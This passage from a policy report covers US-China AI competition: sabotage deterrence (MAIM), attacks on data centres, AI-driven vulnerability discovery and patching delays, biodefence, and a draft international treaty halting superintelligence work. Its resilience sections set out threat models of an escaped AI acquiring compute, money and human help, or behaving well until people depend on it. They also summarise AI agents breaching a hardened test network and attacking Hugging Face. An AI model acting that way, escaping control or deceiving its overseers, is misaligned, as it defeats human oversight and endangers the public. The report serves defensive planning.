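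Destroying a whole national AI industry would be far harder than stopping one project. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack would also have to be large to erase the American lead. As a rough rule, each halving of American research compute shortens that lead by 3.25 months. Destroying a fifth of the compute would therefore shorten it by about one month in the long run, and China would have to destroy three quarters of the compute to erase a lead of 6.5 months.

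A country may also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China's leaders could well prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but they think this could change if one side could plainly see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

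Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They regard an attempt to gain total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. This view might help a government justify an attack domestically, but the victim, which decides whether to retaliate, need not accept it.

### When delay is not enough

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state that thinks superintelligence would bring it permanent security, because it risks losing only a few months. Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, go further. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it ends up about as badly off either way.

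A calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state from racing. Suppose the state values winning the race at 100 points, holding back at zero and having its project sabotaged at minus 20. It would do better to race unless the sabotage had more than about an 83 per cent chance of success. If its rival also threatened heavy punishment, so that the state valued being sabotaged at minus 100, any chance above 50 per cent would be enough to deter it.

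A state that cannot reliably sabotage a rival's AI project has to threaten something worse. Researchers call the threat of sabotage deterrence by denial, because sabotage makes the project unlikely to succeed, and they call the worse threat deterrence by punishment. Abecassis considers punishment more dangerous here because it means threatening targets unrelated to the AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits come from slowing and exposing the project rather than deterring it. A project that has spent heavily on protection will also be harder to threaten next time.

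### A reason to hold back

A state that holds back also needs to believe that its rival will do the same. In the example above, suppose the state thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival will secretly continue and win, an outcome the state values at minus 100. Sabotage would now need an 88 per cent chance of success to deter the state, up from 83 per cent, because holding back has become less attractive.

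Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) see mutual restraint as the main attraction of threatening sabotage. In a race, each country tries to speed itself up and slow its rival down. If both are vulnerable to sabotage, both have a reason to slow down.

The threat of sabotage may persist even when a state behaves well. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that would exist in any race to superintelligence. They are partly right, since bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without MAIM. But a government that adopts sabotage as official policy also prepares for it, and its rival will notice the preparations.

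While the United States leads, the threat also restrains it more than China, because American projects are the most likely to cross a line first. Accepting MAIM would therefore give China something close to a veto over those projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American president who accepted this could look weak. They describe an alternative in which the United States fortifies and conceals its projects and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky too, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines.

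### Automated research, dispersed computing and copied weights

Three developments could make sabotage harder to use as a threat, even if it would work today.

Automated research makes rivals more frightened and gives them less time to think. Mazarr is less worried than most because he expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and reach some fields years before others, so no single moment will settle who dominates. But if research keeps accelerating, those steps could come so quickly that a government has only weeks to judge whether the latest one was decisive.

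Sabotage becomes harder if developers learn to train a frontier model across many smaller sites, because an attacker has to find and disable more of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could eventually check such sites without revealing company secrets, but Arnold warns that this technology may arrive too late. Chinese companies also already rent data centres in other countries. Attacking one would mean attacking a country such as Malaysia, and quite possibly destroying American-designed chips.

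Stealing a rival's model weights can reduce the need for sabotage, because a state that has its rival's best model is no longer far behind. Hendrycks and colleagues include such theft on their escalation ladder as a form of covert sabotage. But copying also makes a completed model almost impossible to destroy, because bombing one data centre removes computing power but leaves copies of the weights elsewhere.

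Better security stops some theft, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks both stop working, only missiles will be left to threaten with. That would be dangerous, but it is a poor reason to leave models unprotected, because the harm from stolen models is already likely, while the benefit of staying open to sabotage depends on a form of deterrence that nobody has shown to work.

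### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them weak or missing for AI.

| What matters | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A launch, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress without an obvious line |
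| Warning | Both sides can see missiles coming | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them isn't |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | Clear for a missile, often unclear for covert sabotage |
| Ability to respond after an attack | Submarines and other weapons survive | Uncertain, especially against a far more capable AI |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
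| Control of the technology | Warheads can't launch themselves | AI agents might act on their own |
| Shared understanding | Both sides knew what would happen | Governments have not settled what would happen |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that some of these differences don't matter. Under MAIM, states act before a rival succeeds, so they don't need to survive an attack and then retaliate. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though it often fell short of the theory, and that MAIM would only have to last some years, until states could build something more stable.

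They are right that MAIM and nuclear deterrence don't need to work in the same way, but Mazarr worries specifically about acting early. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM a side gains by striking in time.

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts numbers on this difference. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is larger than

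*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth only about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth 9,100. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make it much safer to wait.

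In the model, the first country to build human-level AI dominates the other completely if the AI obeys it, and both countries are ruined if the AI escapes control, so waiting isn't safe. This result depends heavily on assuming that nuclear weapons would no longer protect the loser. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep them useful. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. If they are right, the fear behind MAIM is much harder to justify, and there is less reason to risk a war over a rival's superintelligence.

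In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth prefers a comparison with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The strategist Thomas Schelling used the game to explain how people who don't want a disaster can still cause one by raising the risk to frighten each other. The comparison fits a dispute over sabotage, where each government might attack a little more openly in the hope that the other would back down.

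### Iran's attacks on data centres

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Fire, power loss and firefighting water caused harm, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The outages affected banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

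Several cloud sites failed together, although cloud companies usually plan for losing one at a time. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, found that the usual backup arrangements broke down as a result. AP had first described the disruption as local and limited.

Recovery has been slow. In September, more than 130 services at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored just five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon also said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones.

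These attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage and hard to repair. AI data centres are usually much larger than the ones Iran hit, and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. But Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI developer with spare chips and a second copy of its weights could do the same, so losing a building for six months might delay the project by less than that.

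The attacks also changed the UAE's plans for data centres. It had intended to put five gigawatts of AI computing on one campus. According to six people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, it will now probably spread most of the project over several sites, and officials are considering air defences and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned. If other countries react the same way, actual attacks will lead them to disperse and fortify their data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid.

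The attacks are much weaker evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war, has no nuclear weapons and was not trying to stop a superintelligence project. An attack by China on an American data centre in peacetime would be a very different decision. But Iran's threat in April against the first part of the UAE campus is still relevant, because the site is near an air base that hosts American troops. If a state attacked a site like that only to stop an AI project, the other side could easily see it as an attack on its forces.

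### Fewer accidents, more risk of war

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could make accidents less likely if it slowed both countries' most dangerous research. It could also make war more likely, because each side would be preparing to attack the other.

| Invented case | Own accidents | Rival's accidents | Misuse | War | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats of sabotage | 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 25.4% |
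| Both slow down, war slightly more likely | 7% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 21.9% |
| Both slow down, war much more likely | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 27.7% |
| Neither slows down, war slightly more likely | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 26.9% |

If the threats cut both accident risks to 7 per cent, the risk of war could triple to about 9 per cent before the total risk increased. MAIM could therefore be worthwhile even if it made the world noticeably more tense. If neither country slows down, any increase in the risk of war adds to the total without any offsetting reduction in accident risk.

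The totals treat every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone would accept a much higher risk of war to prevent it than someone who thinks AI accidents will mostly be limited and repairable.

Threats of sabotage could also cause accidents or make them worse. If a laboratory's systems start to behave strangely, its staff would have to consider both a foreign attack and their own AI as possible causes. During the Hugging Face incident, a government that expected Chinese sabotage might have blamed Beijing before OpenAI found the real cause. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would help in such cases if each side believed what the other told it.

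Threats of sabotage could also discourage honest reporting. A company that publishes how much of its research AI now does helps outsiders judge the danger, but it may also show a rival that it has crossed the threshold for sabotage. Governments might then press companies to publish less, which would make outside evaluators' work harder.

### How much works without an agreement

A state can spy on its rival or prepare ways to disrupt a project without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Forms between these require at least a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Governments could develop one through private talks or public statements, without either side promising to limit its AI.

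Neither the United States nor China seems to have said publicly which kind of AI project it would treat as an intolerable threat. Without such a statement, a government that relies on the threat of sabotage would have to hope that its rival correctly guesses which projects would provoke it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Those activities are easier to see than automated research, and a state would have more time to respond. But such a line would stop all advanced AI, not just its most dangerous uses, and rivals would be very unlikely to accept that without an agreement. Because Taiwan makes so many of the best chips, threatening chip production could also raise the risk of war there.

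RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States gathers better intelligence, continues its own AI development and makes its data centres harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts more weight on surviving a dangerous period than on winning the race or restricting it. These plans do less to slow a reckless project, but most of their recommendations would still be useful if the rival ignored them, and a government with no good way of striking would give up little by promising not to strike first.

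A government that wants to keep sabotage as a last resort doesn't have to make it a public doctrine. It can improve its intelligence gathering and tell its rival privately that fully automated AI research without outside checks would be a grave concern. It can also ask what would alarm the rival. It should decide in advance who may approve an attack and how much evidence they need, because officials may have very little time to judge a warning.

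## Preparing society for attacks and accidents from any country's AI

Societal defences reduce the harm that dangerous AI does, whoever built or misused it, whereas sabotage, chip controls and slowdowns are meant to change who builds it and when. Of all the measures a country can take without an agreement, societal defences depend least on what the rival does. They work equally well against an American model, a Chinese one, a stolen copy or a model that anybody can download.

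Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect these defences to matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed it could match that model for a tenth of the cost. Once many small organisations can build a dangerous model, no government can supervise them all, and some will leave out the safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues compare preparing for such models to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for a warmer world. About 27 per cent of climate finance goes to that preparation.

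Suppose, in the earlier example with invented numbers, that better defences prevented a fifth of all catastrophic accidents and misuse. The total risk would fall from 25.4 to 21.2 per cent, the same reduction a country would get by halving the accident risk from its own AI. If the rival then became careless and its accident risk rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the defences would stop a fifth of those accidents too, and the total would be 24.6 per cent. A country that had only made its own AI safer would face a total risk of 25.6 per cent, slightly above the original 25.4.

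### Avoiding, withstanding and recovering from harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide harm from AI into three stages: someone uses AI dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. For example, a criminal might trick an employee of an arms manufacturer with an AI-written email, get into the company's network, and sell its weapon designs to a foreign government.

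The company can make such an attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff contact details private. It can limit the initial harm by giving very few people access to the designs, so that tricking one employee isn't enough. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents on its servers, which makes what is stolen less useful.

The same approach works for very different dangers. In this table, the measures against cyberattacks and loss of control come from Bernardi and colleagues, and most of those against disease come from IFP.

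| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Deliberately spread disease | AI making decisions that people can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early and prosecute attackers across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions until the AI has proved trustworthy |
| Withstand | Fix software flaws and share warnings | Wear respirators and clean the indoor air | Require human approval, audit decisions and protect whistleblowers |
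| Recover | Use backup power and practise restarting the grid | Produce vaccines and drugs quickly | Take harmful AI systems out of important roles |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build these defences as uneven and largely untested. Researchers are still working out how to measure a whole society's ability to cope, which is the aim of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025). A government can start testing without a complete measure. For example, it can ask a hospital to restore its records from a backup, time how long that takes and see what goes wrong.

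### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

To fix a software flaw, somebody has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and every user has to install it. Attackers can use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the fix.

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of these flaws from the start of 2026 to 9 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That total includes flaws that people found without AI.

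The later steps haven't kept up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its public records show how many of those findings reach each stage.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
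|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

The first delay is in checking, since outside firms had examined only about a sixth of the findings. The next is in reporting, since fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers, and Anthropic (2026) says it lacks the capacity to report them all. Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them.

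VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, far fewer than the 629 fixes Anthropic reports, and only 15 of the 217 were new since September. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that Anthropic's figure is higher because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. That makes it the better count of fixes, but on either figure most of the reported flaws remain open.

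VulnCheck also considers the findings less important than Anthropic suggests. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the project, because its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them. The severity ratings are a bigger concern. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

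Poor vulnerability reports use up the time of the people who write the fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. KIberblick's much smaller project double-checks each finding and includes proof with its report. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since small projects can choose easier targets, but it suggests that sending fewer, better reports may get more flaws fixed.

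### PHP: two years, two months and a day

A case from October 2026 shows how the delays add up. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Its developers had known about a weakness for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They didn't think it was urgent and couldn't agree on how to fix it without breaking other people's software. The team had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

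In August, a researcher whose work OpenAI funded used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol to discover that an attacker could take over a web server through a flaw in PHP. PHP released emergency fixes about two months later, and attackers began exploiting the flaw the same day, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026).

The first official fixes covered only recent versions of PHP, which left out more than a third of the websites that use it. Fixes for some older versions started to appear within hours. But over 800,000 internet hosts run versions so old that they will never get a fix, according to an estimate in Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*.

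Other defences limited the damage. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, started filtering out attacks before most of their owners had installed a fix. Finland shut down several government web services as a precaution. These measures work within hours, but a country can't keep its public services offline for long.

AI turned an old weakness into a usable attack, but people still had to decide how to fix it and persuade millions of website owners to update. Governments could shorten those steps by paying for a few more full-time PHP developers, which would cost very little compared with the damage from one serious attack.

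IFP proposes a larger, three-year programme called Operation Patchlight, which would give AI security tools and free compute to maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. IFP also suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find and fix each one. The translation would need careful testing, since a mistake in a widely used program could cause failures wherever that program runs.

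### An AI attack on a hardened network

Fixing known flaws may not be enough to protect against the newest models. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no route deliberately built in for attackers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it.

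GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded whenever it completed a run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed theories about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and so was an important Windows security feature. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test therefore can't show whether the models would beat a well-run company with an alert security team.

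It does show why such a team is worth having. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives defenders some time to notice it and disconnect the affected computers, but a company whose security staff go home at six could miss all of it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest AI models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. It advises organisations to install fixes within hours, monitor their networks continuously, keep tested backups and take offline any internet-facing system that they can't update or monitor. It also thinks any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

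None of this advice is new, which is partly why it is useful. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review covers 337 incidents and finds that most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. AI had not enabled a new kind of attack in any of the incidents the agency observed. The review came out a month before the AISI results, so it describes what attackers were doing with older models.

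### How long defenders keep their head start

A developer can give defenders a new model before attackers have anything as good. The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Large software companies used this head start well. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

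The head start lasts until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that this takes four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model published in June 2026, matched an American model from February 2026 on individual hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer attacks.

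IFP's estimate, which covers more than hacking, is about eight months. Australia's signals intelligence agency is more pessimistic. Last spring it warned that organisations could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The NCSC expects an open model with abilities comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's during 2027.

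Even five months gives defenders little time. Researchers who find a software flaw usually give the maintainers up to 90 days to fix it before making it public. If a fix takes that long, users have only about two months to install it before a comparable open model arrives. A flaw that defenders discover late in the period may still be unpatched when attackers can find it themselves.

Developers can give defenders a longer head start by letting them use a model before its public release. The US government's early-access programme gives it 30 days with a model, which helps with testing but is too short to fix many of the problems that testing reveals. If a company delays a release for six months as part of a slowdown, it should let defenders such as hospitals and banks use the model during that time, so that they have better tools as well as more time to prepare.

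Early access also has to reach the right people. A volunteer maintainer may have only a free evening to work through findings, while a bank can assign a team to a thousand of them. But each new partner adds a risk that the model could leak or an employee could misuse it. A sensible compromise is to give full access to a limited number of skilled teams and have them do the work for everybody else, with their findings properly checked before they reach a maintainer.

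### Slowing a disease that nobody has seen before

AI could also make it easier to create a biological weapon. Researchers disagree about how much it helps beginners, and experiments up to mid-2025 found no significant effect. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, according to IFP. Defences against disease take years to build, and most would also help in a natural pandemic, so there is a good case for starting before the question is settled.

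**DNA screening** is meant to stop an attack before it begins. Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending specialised companies the sequence they want. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. IFP wants Congress to make screening compulsory in the United States by passing the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act, and wants the White House to provide the screening framework that a 2025 executive order requested. Until screening is compulsory everywhere, a buyer refused by one company can try another, possibly in another country.

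**Early detection** gives people more time to respond. Most medical tests check for one known disease, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a new one. IFP recommends spending $80 million a year, about 24 cents per American, to add it to existing US monitoring of travellers, wastewater and clinics. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every four days, detection 20 days sooner would catch it with 1/32 as many cases.

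**Protective equipment** works against almost anything that spreads through the air. A good respirator fits tightly and filters the air the wearer breathes. A country needs enough of them in storage on the first day of an outbreak, because factories can't make millions overnight and every other country will want them at the same time. Nurses, power-station staff and delivery drivers should get them first, since everyone else depends on their work. IFP wants steady funding for the national stockpile but gives no figure.

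**Cleaner indoor air** protects people even when they don't know there is an outbreak. Ventilation and filters already help. IFP also wants large trials of far-UVC (a kind of ultraviolet light) and glycol vapours, both of which can kill germs in occupied rooms. If the results are good, the government could encourage building owners to install these systems. Nobody should count on either method before those trials, because a method that works in a laboratory may do much less in a crowded school.

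**Vaccines and drugs** take longest. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorisations came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of 100 days. IFP recommends paying to keep factories ready between emergencies, and promising in advance to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Companies have little reason to invest in either if nobody will pay until a pandemic starts.

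These measures work much better together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each infected person infects 2.5 others, and that respirators and cleaner air each reduce infections by 40 per cent. Either measure alone lowers the 2.5 to 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing, but both together lower it to 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks and the country can wait for a vaccine.

### What other countries can do

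Countries other than the United States and China can build nearly all of these defences themselves. The UK has used frontier AI in two trial programmes to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The trials are part of a wider plan to use AI to help defend the public sector, described in the government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

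AISI's tests are useful outside Britain. A small country can't easily build a network like Zero Energy, but it can read the results and change its own security advice. The tests depend on American companies continuing to give AISI access to their models, except for open-weight models, which any competent institute can download and test.

The UK's preparations are still far from complete. An AI-powered attack has kept some of its welfare department's online services down for days. The AI minister promised stronger protections while a cyber security bill was before the House of Lords, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the promises included no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers.

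Some measures work much better when many countries take part. Each country that requires screening of DNA orders leaves buyers with fewer ways around it, and a new disease is easier to stop if the country where it first appears is looking for it. Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for sequencing in poorer ones. Open-source software also benefits from wide participation, because a fix that Germany or Japan pays for protects American and Chinese users as well.

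IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing AI risks, and include China. They could do this without a binding agreement. They could also share warnings about attacks in progress, which would most help countries with few security experts.

### When attack is easier than defence

Defenders have a natural advantage in some areas. Software companies can use AI to check their own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect a billion devices. IFP therefore thinks AI could help defenders stay ahead in cybersecurity if they act quickly.

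IFP is much less optimistic about biology. Attackers mostly lack knowledge and practical skill, which AI may be able to supply much faster than the factories, equipment and better buildings that defenders mostly need. Protecting a whole population also takes much longer than patching software. Societal defences may only reduce the number of deaths, so developers still have to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of public models.

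AI can also adapt to defences. Software that recognises known attacks is little use against a model that invents a new one, as the models did in Zero Energy. IFP estimates that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months. At that rate, attackers would become more than five times as capable between an organisation's annual security reviews.

The safest choice is a defence that doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. An offline backup is useful however the intruder got in. A respirator filters a new virus as well as an old one, and an engineer who can run a power station by hand doesn't need to know why the computers failed. Such defences can be slow and old-fashioned, and companies are often tempted to remove them to save money.

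### Can resilience help against AI far more capable than people?

The hardest case is loss of control of a system that is much better than people at nearly everything. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armed forces hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make better ones. Societal defences can clearly help with this version. A country can keep people in charge of important decisions and remove an AI that performs badly, if it starts while some people still know how to do the work.

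These measures would plausibly also help in a sudden crisis. An escaped AI still needs computers to run on, and probably money and human help. Secure networks, careful banks and screened DNA orders would make these harder to get, which would slow the AI down and give people more chances to notice it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July relied on ordinary security flaws, and the first serious escapes may involve systems that are very good at hacking but still make obvious mistakes. Stopping one of those systems could also persuade governments to act before a more capable one exists.

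One objection is that these defences work only against an opponent defenders can roughly understand. A far more capable AI could find weaknesses nobody had thought of, or behave well until people depended on it. Human approval offers little protection when the person can't judge what the AI proposes, and recovery plans are useless if nobody can carry them out. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to rely on AI auditors to check AI decisions, and that the auditors would then need checking too. They also warn that some damage may be permanent even if a problem goes unchecked only briefly.

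Defence against an escaped AI system depends heavily on whether the defenders have AI that they can trust and that is about as capable as the escaped system. They won't have this if the escaped system is the strongest in the world, or if their own AI has the same hidden flaw. Having several different defensive systems would reduce the danger, as would keeping simple physical controls, such as a way to cut a data centre's power that no computer can override.

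Resilience therefore seems likely to help against AI that is somewhat more capable than people, and much less likely to help as the gap grows. IFP thinks better resilience could raise the level of danger at which a slowdown becomes necessary. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a government can test its defences, but it is a poor argument for building a system far more capable than people, because nobody can run a realistic drill against one beforehand.

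## What only an agreement can do, and what can be prepared without one

Whatever a country does alone, its rival remains free to be careless. The United States can publish safety methods, restrict chips and strengthen its hospitals, but a Chinese company still decides how much risk to take with its next model. In the earlier invented example, a country that eliminated its own accidents would still face a total risk of 17.1 per cent, more than half of it from its rival's AI.

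A country acting alone also can't stop for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that the United States may be able to regulate without a deal. That is a good argument for a modest slowdown, but not for a halt that might have to last decades.

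### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the full text of an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. Everyone could keep using existing AI.

The main limits apply to the number of calculations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

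| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Allowed without a report |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing, and only with methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are so strict that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again, a model that was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better training methods. Exceptions would be possible for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

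Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find and move these clusters, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Running at full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training a banned model in secret would therefore take either a long time or enough chips to attract attention.

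The draft also bans research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about a fifth of one chip after four years to give the same protection, and inspectors would have to worry about home computers. The research ban seems the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a researcher can have an idea without using any chips. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

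The United States and China would be the first members of a governing council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto the technical staff's decisions, although the head of that staff could tighten a limit for 30 days in an emergency. Punishments would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to sabotage.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement would have drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everybody would lose some benefits of better AI, and inspections might expose secrets. A government could also misuse its power to track chips and researchers. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one company could end up controlling a superintelligence.

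### If one side cheats or never joins

The draft agreement is of little use if China never joins. Chinese companies would overtake the best American models within months, and American companies could not legally train models to match theirs. A few parts, such as the chip register and protection for whistleblowers, would still be useful in the United States.

If both countries join and one cheats in secret, the agreement can still work, because a cheat with few chips needs a long time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors and spies together have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden project. A project that finishes in two months with 100,000 chips would escape detection 81 per cent of the time. With 10,000 chips, the same work would take 20 months and would escape only 12 per cent of the time. (A smaller project is also harder to spot, so the real difference would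 be smaller.)

Nobody yet knows how many chips China would have to declare under an agreement. The range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is wide enough to hide 13 projects of 100,000 chips each. Chinese police could probably find many of the smuggled chips if Beijing wanted them to, but American inspectors would need convincing evidence that few remained hidden.

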